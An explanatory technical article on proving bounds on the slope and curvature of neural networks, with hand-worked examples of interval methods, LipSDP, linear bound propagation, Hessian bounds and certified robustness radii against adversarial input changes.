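# Why certify the smoothness and curvature of learned functions in safety-critical and physics-informed models

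## What does it mean to certify the slope or curvature of a learned function?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the coordinates of a point in space, and returns one or more numbers. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers then use the network to control a machine or as a surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of a slow simulation.

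To certify the slope or curvature of a learned function is to prove a limit on it that holds at every input in a stated region, including untested inputs. The slope is how fast the output changes as an input changes, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. Models are usually judged by their error on examples held back from training, which measures the accuracy of the outputs at those points but not the slope or curvature.

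### Definitions

Let f be a network with n inputs and one output. If n is two, we can treat the inputs as a position on a map and the output as the height of the ground there.

The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the output changes with each input, ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). On the map it is an arrow pointing in the steepest uphill direction, longer where the ground is steeper. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which are fixed here.) A network with several outputs has one input gradient per output, and the Jacobian is the matrix with these gradients as its rows, Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of one output, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. It describes how the ground curves, such as upward in every direction in a bowl, or upward in one direction and downward in another at a mountain pass.

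The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope. It is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. A global constant covers all inputs, while a local one covers only a stated region and can be much smaller. For example, tanh(10x) has a global constant of 10, its slope at zero, but its local constant between x = 1 and x = 2 is below 0.000001 because the function is nearly flat there. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard (*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, 2025), so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. Practical methods instead compute a proven upper limit on L.

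A curvature bound is a number K such that ‖H(x)‖ ≤ K throughout a region, where H is the Hessian of f and ‖H(x)‖ is the strongest bending at x in any direction. Then ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ whenever the straight line between x and y stays inside the region, so moving one unit along that line changes the gradient by at most K.

A function is monotone in an input xᵢ if it never falls as xᵢ increases. For a differentiable function, this means ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 everywhere in the region. For a function that never rises, the inequality is reversed. If the condition holds for only some inputs, the function is partially monotone. A function is convex if f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) for any two points x and y in the region and every t between 0 and 1, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth function with Hessian H(x), this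 is equivalent to vᵀH(x)v ≥ 0 at every x and for every direction v, so the function never curves downward.

### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Suppose the true function is g and the network computes f(x) = g(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x). The network's values are wrong by at most 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 10, because the derivative of the error is 10 cos(1000x). The second derivative of the error is −10,000 sin(1000x), so the curvature is wrong by up to 10,000. Each differentiation multiplies the maximum error by 1000, the frequency of the sine term. *ARC* (2022), a paper on robots that learn by imitation, proves the general case. For any tolerance ε and any large number D, adding ε sin(b(x − x₀)) with b = 2D/ε keeps the values accurate to within ε but makes the slope at x₀ wrong by 2D.

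A test that accepts errors of 0.01 passes this network at every point. A stricter test also passes it if the test points happen to lie at multiples of π/1000, where the sine is zero. Irregular test points would expose this ripple, but for any finite set of points, some other error is zero at all of them and large or steep in between. Neural networks can represent such highly localised functions, so evaluations at points cannot give tight guaranteed bounds without strong further assumptions, as *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) points out.

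A network can have a small average error and a large worst-case error even in its values, before anyone takes a derivative. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 points of a wavy one-dimensional function. Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times larger. They also proved that if all we know about the target is that it is some network of a given architecture, the number of samples needed to guarantee accuracy everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth. With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an accuracy of about 0.001 takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This result covers the worst case over a whole class of unknown functions, whereas a proof about a trained network can use its known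 weights.

A limit on curvature rules out the ripple. Let e = f − g be the error in one dimension, with |e| ≤ ε and |e″| ≤ M throughout the region. For a step of length h, Taylor's theorem gives e(x + h) = e(x) + h e′(x) + ½h² e″(ξ) for some ξ between x and x + h. Rearranging gives |e′(x)| ≤ 2ε/h + Mh/2. The best choice, h = 2√(ε/M), yields |e′(x)| ≤ 2√(εM), provided the region has room for a step of that length. For the ripple, ε is 0.01 and M is 10,000, so the bound on the slope error is 20, and the actual error is 10. If the network has a proven curvature bound of 5 and physics limits the curvature of g to 1, then M is at most 6 and, with the same ε, the slope error cannot exceed 0.49.

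Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, use a version of this inequality for root-mean-square errors, in which the square of the slope error is at most the value error times the curvature error. They fitted 120 formulas from physics in three ways, and in 356 of the 360 fits the slope error was within a factor of two of the maximum the inequality allows. Reducing the value error therefore reduced the slope error only when the curvature error did not grow enough to offset the gain. Networks trained with Adam, the most common training algorithm, had over 10 per cent more curvature than the target on 25 of the 120 formulas, and in one case 3.31 times as much. The paper proposes a rival design, but the relation also held for the ordinary networks.

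### Where wrong slopes do damage

An optimiser searches for the lowest point of a function by stepping against its gradient. When a surrogate supplies the gradient, a short step is certain to go downhill on the true function only while the gradient's error is smaller in magnitude than the true gradient. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) warns that steps may fail to reduce the function once the two are similar in size. The true gradient shrinks to zero near an optimum, so even a modest error eventually exceeds it.

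Some controllers also depend on slopes. The imitation-learning robots in *ARC*, for example, improve their actions by following the slope of a learned score. In a toy driving problem, two ways of fitting that score both gave quite accurate values after 600 training passes, but the one that included the known part of the score exactly had a lower slope error. Physical equations depend on slope and curvature even more directly, because they are made up of derivatives. The heat equation, ∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x², relates the rate of change of the temperature u to its curvature in space. A ripple of 0.01 sin(1000x) in u, too small for most thermometers to detect, changes the right-hand side by up to 10,000κ.

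Trained networks can make such errors in practice. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, trained four surrogate networks on simulations of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast well, with relative errors under about 0.12 over 100 steps. The researchers then computed how the later temperature of a small patch depends on the initial state, and compared each network's gradient with the simulator's using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same spatial pattern. The best forecaster averaged about 0.8, but the second-best averaged about 0.3, no better than the worst forecaster.

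Curvature can also have the wrong sign. Chemists use networks that predict the energy of a crystal from the positions of its atoms, and an arrangement is stable only if the energy curves upward in every direction around it. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared three published networks with quantum-mechanical calculations. When the networks split two to one, the majority's prediction matched the calculations in 55 of 57 cases if it was upward curvature, but in only 5 of 56 if it was downward. The researchers chose the directions partly from the networks' own predictions, so these counts don't give a general error rate. Nine of ten selected states that were stable on the learned energy surfaces slid back into a neighbouring state when the researchers recomputed them with the quantum-mechanical method.

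### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a network has a given property everywhere in a region of inputs, usually a box or a ball. It covers one particular set of weights, so it no longer applies after retraining. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, write the property as J(f(x)) ≤ 0 for all x in the region, where J measures how far an output violates the property. The property holds if the largest value of J over the region is zero or less. Otherwise, any input where J is positive is a counterexample. To certify slope or curvature, J is applied to derivatives of f instead of its outputs.

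We can certify by hand a network with one input and two neurons, f(x) = 3 tanh(x) − tanh(2x). The region is the interval from 0 to 1, and the property is that f rises throughout it. The slope is f′(x) = 3s(x) − 2s(2x), where s(z) = 1 − tanh²(z) equals 1 at zero and falls as z increases from there. We bound the slope separately on each half of the interval. For x between 0 and ½, the first term is at least 3s(½) = 2.36 and the second subtracts at most 2, so the slope is at least 0.36. For x between ½ and 1, the first term is at least 3s(1) = 1.26 and the second subtracts at most 2s(1) = 0.84, so the slope is at least 0.42. Four evaluations of s therefore prove that the slope is positive at every point in the interval. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the chain rule extends this interval reasoning to the gradients of whole networks.

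Testing gives a weaker guarantee than certification. Random test points can support a claim about the average error that holds with a stated probability, but no number of them can establish what happens at every untested input. A deliberate search for counterexamples, called an attack, finds faults better than random testing does. A single counterexample refutes the property, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the search may have been poor.

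A training penalty raises the loss whenever a derivative has the wrong sign or size. It too acts only at sampled points. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues trained a network with such a penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending, in which the output should rise with 4 of the 13 inputs. Starting from one record, they varied each of the four inputs alone, and the output never fell as that input rose. But when they searched over combinations of inputs, they found a second record that had a higher score even though those four inputs were the same or lower and the other nine were unchanged. They also report that the plain form of their penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero. Penalties are still useful because they produce networks that are easier to certify.

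A verifier is a program that looks for proofs of this kind. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Without the cut at ½, the hand calculation above would have given a lowest possible slope of 1.26 − 2 = −0.74, which is a correct lower limit but doesn't prove the property, even though the property is true. A verifier that stopped there would be sound but incomplete, and would have to answer "unknown". Cutting the region into smaller and smaller pieces removes most such cases. For smooth networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab's method of repeated cutting works to any positive tolerance the user chooses, but a slope whose minimum is exactly zero can remain undecided however long the cutting continues.

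### Kinks in ReLU networks

Whether a claim about curvature makes sense depends on the activation function. A network built from ReLUs, the very common activation max(0, z), is piecewise linear, so its surface consists of flat facets that meet at creases. In the simplest case, f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), the gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons whose input wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. When x crosses the crease of neuron i, where that input is zero, the gradient jumps by aᵢwᵢ.

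The second derivative of such a network is zero inside every facet and undefined on the creases. Sampling the Hessian at random points would give zero each time and might suggest that the slope never changes, although it changes at the creases. A surface with a crease has no finite curvature bound K, because the gradient jumps there. A ReLU network is also useless for the heat equation as it stands, because ∂²u/∂x² is zero wherever it is defined. Lipschitz constants and monotonicity still make sense for these networks, as does convexity under the cable definition. Liu, Han and colleagues note that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex.

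Claims about curvature therefore need smooth activations. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most 4/(3√3), about 0.77, in absolute value. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a ReLU with the corner rounded off, and its second derivative is at most ¼. For a single layer of softplus neurons, Ibata and colleagues compute a curvature bound directly from the weights, K = ¼ Σ |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖². A smooth function can still have large curvature. The second derivative of tanh(1000x), for example, reaches about 770,000. Sharifi and Fazlyab observe that verification research has concentrated on ReLU networks, and many of its best tools are inefficient or inapplicable for smooth ones.

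### Properties that derivative bounds can express

- The size of the slope, ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ L, limits sensitivity: a small disturbance of the input causes at most L times as large a change in the output.
- The sign of the slope, ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0, expresses monotonicity, for instance that a credit score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same.
- The sign of the curvature, vᵀH(x)v ≥ 0 for all v, expresses convexity, which guarantees an optimiser that any local minimum is also the lowest point in the region.
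- Equations among derivatives express physical laws. A network rarely satisfies one exactly, so the certificate limits the residual, the amount by which the equation fails: for the heat equation, |∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x²| ≤ ε at every position and time in the region.

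## How are slope and curvature bounds computed, and how tight are they?

Practical methods for bounding a network's slope or curvature almost always overestimate it, by anything from one per cent to a factor of several thousand. The sources of the excess are easiest to see in a network small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = tanh(2x) − 0.5 tanh(3x), for x between −1 and 1.

The example network has one input and two hidden tanh neurons, with input weights 2 and 3 and output weights 1 and −0.5. Its slope is f′(x) = 2 sech²(2x) − 1.5 sech²(3x), where sech²(z) = 1 − tanh²(z) is the slope of tanh. The slope is 0.5 at zero, peaks at about 0.69 near x = ±0.31 and falls to about 0.13 at x = ±1. The output therefore increases with x throughout this interval, and a good method should be able to prove it.

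### Norm products, intervals and cutting

The bound on the Lipschitz constant that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Here the first layer has norm √(2² + 3²) = 3.61 and the second √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. The tanh activation does not increase the bound, because its slope never exceeds 1. The product is 4.03, nearly six times the true maximum of 0.69, and it does not indicate the sign of the slope.

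Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a formula with a range. When we subtract one range from another, the lower limit is the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, and the upper limit is the highest of the first minus the lowest of the second. A product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. Over the whole domain, 2 sech²(2x) lies between 0.14 and 2, and 1.5 sech²(3x) lies between 0.01 and 1.5, so their difference, the slope, lies between −1.36 and 1.99. The upper limit is half the norm product, but the range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't determine the slope's sign. The −1.36 comes from combining the first term at x = 1 with the second term at x = 0, and no single input produces both values.

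Smaller cells reduce this mismatch. Since f′(x) = f′(−x), we need only consider [0, 1]. If we halve every cell whose lower limit is not yet positive, the cuts fall at 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75:

| Cell | Proven lower limit on the slope | True lowest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

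All five limits are positive, so the network rises everywhere on [−1, 1]. They are well below the true values, but they only have to be above zero to prove the sign. Gründler and colleagues also combine intervals and cutting to enclose the Jacobians and Hessians of deeper networks. They prove that the gap between their upper and lower limits on a network's overall size, derivatives included, shrinks geometrically as the cutting proceeds.

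### From finitely many slopes to a whole region

With a curvature bound, we can prove the same property from slopes at single points. The second derivative of the worked network is f″(x) = 4 tanh″(2x) − 4.5 tanh″(3x). Since |tanh″| is at most 0.7698, |f″| is at most 8.5 × 0.7698 = 6.54.

We divide [−1, 1] into 52 equal cells and compute the slope at each midpoint. Every point is within 1/52 of its cell's midpoint, and the slope changes by at most 6.54 per unit, so the slope at any point differs from the slope at that midpoint by at most 6.54/52 = 0.126. The lowest midpoint slope is 0.136, in the two outermost cells, so the slope is positive everywhere on the interval.

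The argument works for any number of inputs. If ∂f/∂xᵢ has the positive value s at a point p, and K is a curvature bound, then ∂f/∂xᵢ stays positive throughout the ball of radius s/K around p. The proof is complete once such balls cover the region. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) turns this into an algorithm called LipVor. It assigns every point in the region to the nearest checked point, which divides the region into cells with flat sides. The farthest point in a cell is always a corner, so the algorithm only has to check that each corner is closer than s/K to the cell's checked point. If some corner is too far away, LipVor adds a corner to the checked points and repeats. It usually picks one near a large slope, where the new ball should be big, and occasionally one near the smallest slope, where a counterexample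 is more likely.

The balls are larger where the slope is steeper, so about 20 well-placed points would cover the worked network's domain, compared with 52 evenly spaced ones. Polo-Molina and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of points LipVor needs either to show that the slope is positive or to find a point where it is below a chosen threshold ε. The limit is the volume of the region, slightly enlarged, divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε/(2K). With ε set to the worked network's lowest slope, this gives 104 points. For a network with five inputs, the same ε and K, and a region of the same width in every direction, it gives more than 70 billion.

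A tighter K reduces the number of cells we need to check. The true curvature of the example network never exceeds about 1.16, and with that value ten equal cells would be enough. Even without knowing the true curvature, we can tighten K by computing it separately for each part of the region. Between x = 0.75 and x = 1, both neurons are in the flatter part of tanh, and interval arithmetic gives |f″| ≤ 1.22. A single check at x = 0.875, where the slope is 0.196, then covers the whole cell, because the slope can change by at most 0.125 × 1.22 = 0.153 between there and either end.

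### Tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Norm products are loose partly because they ignore cancellation between neurons. If we change the output weight of −0.5 in the worked network to +0.5, the norm product is still 4.03, but the slope at zero rises from 0.5 to 3.5. The two networks have the same norms, so a bound that uses only norms has to be valid for both.

A loop transformation recovers some of the cancellation. It splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder. For example, tanh(z) = z/2 + r(z), where the slope of r lies between −½ and ½. The straight parts combine exactly, with slope ½(1 × 2 − 0.5 × 3) = 0.25. Only the remainders need a norm product, and it is half the old one, or 2.02. The new bound is 0.25 + 2.02 = 2.27, down from 4.03. In a deep network, LipLT multiplies the matrices of the straight parts together before taking a norm, so terms can cancel across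 several layers.

Sharifi and Fazlyab adapt LipLT to a limited region by computing a separate range of slopes for each neuron. They prove that setting the straight line's slope to half of each neuron's maximum slope never gives a worse bound than the norm product. Using the midpoint of each neuron's range instead can give a worse one. In one of their two-neuron examples, the norm product is 6.22, half the maximum slope gives 6.09, and the midpoint gives 6.56.

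LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses the facts about the activation more fully. Take two inputs of the worked network a distance d apart, and let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting changes in the outputs of the neurons. Because tanh always rises, with slope at most 1, we have a₁(2d − a₁) ≥ 0 and a₂(3d − a₂) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by a₁ − 0.5a₂, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

4d² − (a₁ − 0.5a₂)² = 2a₁(2d − a₁) + ⅔a₂(3d − a₂) + (2d − a₁ − 0.5a₂)² + a₂²/6.

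Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most 2d and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. LipSDP finds such proofs automatically by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem. Here the unknowns are the multipliers (2 and ⅔ above) and the constant (4 above), and the program minimises the constant. No smaller bound can follow from these facts alone, because they allow the first neuron to have slope 1 while the second has slope 0. A method must use the actual range of inputs to prove a bound below 2.

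Linear bound propagation does so by replacing constant limits with straight lines. On the cell from 0.25 to 0.5, intervals give a lower bound of −0.05 on the slope, so the halving procedure had to cut again. In this cell, 2 sech²(2x) is at least 2.29 − 2.932x, and 1.5 sech²(3x) is at most 1.52 − 2.495x. Subtracting the lines gives f′(x) ≥ 0.77 − 0.437x, which is at least 0.55 throughout the cell, close to the true minimum of 0.57. Because the lines reflect that both terms fall as x increases, the bound is tight enough that the cell needs no further cut.

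*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the chain rule for deep ReLU networks. The method first bounds the input of every neuron over the region. A neuron whose input is always positive has slope 1, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0. The other neurons are undecided, because their slope could be 0 or 1, or anything in between when the input is exactly zero. The method then works back from the output layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and neuron slopes. At an undecided neuron, it has to bound the product of two unknowns, the neuron's slope and the derivative J arriving from the later layers.

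Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives the product the same range, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead bound it between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which halves the gap from 3 to 1.5. They prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. An earlier method, RecurJac, is the same calculation with intervals at these neurons. Other researchers have extended linear bounds to the equations of physics, for example in ∂-CROWN.

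### Exact answers and hardness

For a ReLU network, a mixed-integer program can in principle find the exact Lipschitz constant. A neuron is undecided if its input z can be negative or positive, within bounds l < 0 and u > 0. Each undecided neuron, with output a, gets a binary variable δ and the constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), which force a = z when δ = 1 and a = 0 when δ = 0. Because δ also equals the neuron's slope, a solver can search over the values of δ for the largest gradient. Thirty undecided neurons allow about a billion combinations, although a solver can rule out many of them together. Tanh neurons can't be encoded this way because their slope varies continuously.

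Shi and colleagues compared these methods on small fully connected ReLU networks with 16 inputs. They measured the size of an input change by the largest change in any single input. LipSDP uses Euclidean distance instead, so they multiplied its results by √16 = 4, which puts LipSDP at a disadvantage.

| Method | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer | 128 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
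| Norm product | 24.3 | 33.0 | 49.4 |
| LipSDP, converted | 21.5 (11 s) | 27.3 (103 s) | none after 1,000 s |
| RecurJac | 12.4 (17 s) | 20.3 (17 s) | 47.2 (17 s) |
| Linear bound propagation | 12.3 (7 s) | 17.5 (6 s) | 35.7 (7 s) |
| Mixed-integer program | 12.1, exact (16 s) | 102.6 when stopped at 1,000 s | 456.9 when stopped at 1,000 s |

On the smallest network, the linear bound is within about 1 per cent of the exact value. On a network twice as wide, the solver did not find the exact value, and after 1,000 seconds its best proven bound was three times worse than the norm product. Shi and colleagues tightened their own bounds by splitting the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off, rather than by dividing the input box. This lowered one bound from 17.5 to 16.3 and another, after a minute, from 35.7 to 28.7.

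They also tested larger networks that classify images, averaging each bound over 100 test images. For a six-layer convolutional network on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the norm product was 87 million, RecurJac's relaxation gave 714,000 and the linear bound was 25,096, which took 137 seconds per image to compute. The norm product was therefore at least 3,400 times too large. For a network of the same kind on CIFAR-10, even the linear bound was about a million, so it allows an output to change by 1,000 when every pixel changes by 0.001. Nobody knows the true constants of these networks, so the experiments show which bound is tightest but not how close it is to the true value.

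Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, and Polo-Molina and colleagues note that this holds even for simple architectures. Jordan and Dimakis showed that approximating the constant is also hard.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant over a region is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Suppose the formula has m clauses, each of which requires at least one of a few true-or-false conditions to hold. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The network scores each clause by adding up the values of its conditions and capping the sum at 1. It then adds the m scores, subtracts m − 1, subtracts a penalty of m times the total distance of the inputs from the nearest whole numbers, and applies a final ReLU. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output there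 is 1. If none does, the output is zero throughout the cube, because moving inputs away from 0 or 1 never raises the total score by more than the penalty. The Lipschitz constant on the cube is therefore zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Any method guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the constant, however large, could distinguish zero from a positive number and so decide whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard.

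These results concern the worst case over all networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier. But they imply that every fast method with a guarantee is loose on some networks. Some published estimates avoid this difficulty by giving up the guarantee. Shi and colleagues point out that the approximations Virmaux and Scaman derive from the norm product may fall below the true constant, which would make them useless as certificates.

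### Bounding the second derivative

Curvature bounds follow from applying the chain rule twice. For h(x) = f(g(x)) with one input, h″ = f″(g)(g′)² + f′(g)g″. The first term is the bending done by f, magnified by the square of the slope of g, and the second is the bending already present in g, magnified by the slope of f. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the matching inequality for functions with many inputs and outputs:

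K_h ≤ K_f L_g² + L_f K_g,

where L and K are bounds on the Lipschitz constant and curvature of each function. Starting from the input, where the curvature is zero, we apply the inequality once per layer. The method needs the gradient to change at a limited rate, but the second derivative need not exist everywhere. It therefore covers activations such as the ELU, which is a straight line on one side of zero and an exponential on the other.

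For a network with a single output, adding up the contributions of the layers gives an explicit formula for the Hessian. Write zˡ for the inputs to the neurons of layer l, aˡ for their outputs and σ for the activation. Then

H = Σₗ (∂zˡ/∂x)ᵀ · diag(σ″(zˡ) ⊙ ∂f/∂aˡ) · (∂zˡ/∂x),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, diag places the result on the diagonal of a matrix, and the sum runs over the hidden layers. Each layer contributes its own bending, σ″, multiplied twice by the slope from the input to that layer and once by the slope from that layer to the output. Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the three factors separately. They use the loop transformation for the slopes up to each layer, and bound σ″ over the range of inputs that its neurons can actually receive. Their experiments used random networks with two inputs, two to eight layers and 32 neurons per hidden layer. The loop transformation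 gave tighter Lipschitz bounds than norm products at a far lower computing cost than LipSDP.

Even with a single hidden layer, the bound depends on how the formula combines the weights. For the worked network, the basic formula of Entesari and colleagues multiplies separate norms and gives K = 9.31. A refined version first multiplies each neuron's input and output weights, which lowers K to 6.94. The explicit sum over neurons gives the 6.54 used above. The true value, 1.16, is far lower because the two neurons bend in opposite directions and bend most at different inputs.

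Entesari and colleagues also reduce bounds by fixing one of the two points in the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The constant of tanh is 1, but it drops below 0.582 if one point is fixed at x = 2. Such an "anchored" bound only covers changes from that point, which is enough to determine how far a particular input can safely move.

Bounds on successive derivatives give a series of increasingly detailed limits on the network's output. Let c be the centre of a ball of radius ε, and let M be a limit on how fast the Hessian changes. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare three upper limits on f in the ball:

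- from the value at the centre: f(c) + Lε
- from the value and gradient: f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½Kε²
- from the value, gradient and Hessian: f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖ε + ½λε² + ⅙Mε³

Here λ is the strongest upward curvature at c, or zero if there is none. The new part of the paper, published in May 2026, is a layer-by-layer method for computing M. In the worked network the third derivative of f is at most 43 in size, so M = 43. With c = 0, where the value is 0, the slope 0.5 and the curvature 0, the limits are:

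| Radius ε | From the value | With the gradient | With the Hessian | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 7.67 | 0.47 |

Using more derivatives tightens the bound in small regions but can loosen it in large ones, where the ε³ term dominates. Entesari and Fazlyab give the exact crossover points. The gradient tightens the bound when ε is at most 2(L − ‖∇f(c)‖)/K, which is 1.08 here, and the Hessian tightens it further when ε is at most 3(K − λ)/M, which is 0.46. Their program computes all three bounds and keeps the lowest, so it can start with large cells and use the Hessian bound once the cells are small enough.

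Both groups tested their methods on a tanh network that steers a simulated drone and has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. They enclosed all the states the drone could reach in ten time steps, cutting the box of possible states into pieces until the upper and lower limits agreed to within 0.01. Sharifi and Fazlyab report that adding the gradient and a curvature bound reduced the number of pieces from 4.89 million to 0.93 million, and the time from 679 to 386 seconds. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, adding the Hessian cut the pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, the pieces fell from 1.61 million to 435,000, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds, because the program has to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for every piece.

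The method used to compute the Lipschitz constants also affected the total time. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's drone test, norm products took 0.06 seconds to compute, and the search then took 711 seconds. LipLT took 0.16 seconds and the search took 375 seconds. LipSDP took 7.4 seconds, but its tighter bounds reduced the search to 181 seconds. For a smaller controller with two inputs, LipSDP's preparation alone took 0.8 seconds, while the whole calculation with LipLT took 0.53 seconds. A tighter bound that is slower to compute is worth using when the program will apply it to many pieces.

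### Why bounds loosen with depth, dimension and order

Depth compounds errors because each layer's bound multiplies the one before. If every layer's bound is twice as large as it should be, a norm product is 8 times too large after three layers and 64 times after six. Intervals widen in a similar way. For interval matrices A and B, Gründler and colleagues use the inequality

width(AB) ≤ ‖A‖ · width(B) + ‖B‖ · width(A),

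so the uncertainty from earlier steps gets multiplied by the size of the next matrix, which then adds uncertainty of its own. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Shi and colleagues, going from two convolutional layers to four multiplied the norm product by 214 and the linear bound by 56. Some of that growth may be real, since the deeper network may also be steeper. Cutting can repair the loss, but the cost rises quickly. On small random tanh networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab's method needed 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three.

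As the number of inputs grows, the bounds loosen and cutting produces more boxes. In a box that extends a distance ε from its centre in each of n directions, the corners are √n·ε from the centre. The curvature term in the upper limit therefore grows from ½Kε² with one input to ½Knε² with n, a factor of 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Halving a box in every direction produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so ten inputs give 1,024 after one round. Good methods cut only in the directions that help, but if a property depends on all the inputs, they may have to cut in most directions.

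Bounds on higher derivatives magnify any error in the slope bounds. The curvature inequality squares the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, so a slope bound 10 times too large makes that term 100 times too large. Entesari and Fazlyab's formula for M cubes the same constant, which turns the factor of 10 into 1,000. This is one reason experiments with second derivatives have used much smaller networks than those with first derivatives. Shi and colleagues bounded slopes for networks that take photographs as input, whereas the drone controller in the Hessian experiments has six inputs, and Gründler and colleagues' test problems have one or two.

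## What do these bounds guarantee when inputs are noisy or hostile?

By definition, the output of a network with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lr when its input changes by a distance r. For example, if L is 6 and a sensor reading is wrong by at most 0.01, the output is within 0.06 of what the exact reading would have given. This guarantee holds whether the error comes from measurement noise or deliberate tampering.

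For random noise, however, the guarantee is usually very pessimistic. Suppose each of n inputs has an independent error of typical size σ. The error vector then has length about σ√n, so the guaranteed limit on the output change is about Lσ√n. But random errors partly cancel, so even a function with slope L everywhere typically changes by only about Lσ. For a 784-pixel image, the guaranteed limit is 28 times the typical change. An attacker can reach the limit by choosing every error to push the output in the same direction.

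Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. The changes can be too small for a person to see and still make a network misclassify an image. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note that such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, offered an early explanation based on the very large upper bounds they computed for the Lipschitz constants of image networks.

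### From a margin to a safe radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. For a given input, let the margin m be the chosen class's score minus another class's score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that difference. A perturbation of size r can reduce the difference by at most Lr, so the other class can't score higher if r is less than m/L. The certified radius is the smallest m/L across all the other classes.

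L must be the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is the difference between two scores. If we only know that the full vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the margin can change at a rate of up to √2 L, because one score can fall while the other rises. The safe radius is then m/(√2 L).

The network already computes the margin when it classifies an input, so if L is known in advance, a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. As Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate proves that the prediction is stable, but a confident mistake can also be very stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. This is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit because a better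 attack might succeed on more inputs. *LiST* (2026) recommends using the two figures together.

### What the gradient and curvature add

The radius m/L assumes that the margin might fall at the steepest possible rate from the start. The gradient g of the margin gives the actual rate at the input. With a curvature bound K, the margin falls at a rate of at most |g| + Kt at a distance t, so at a distance r it is still at least

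m − |g|r − ½Kr².

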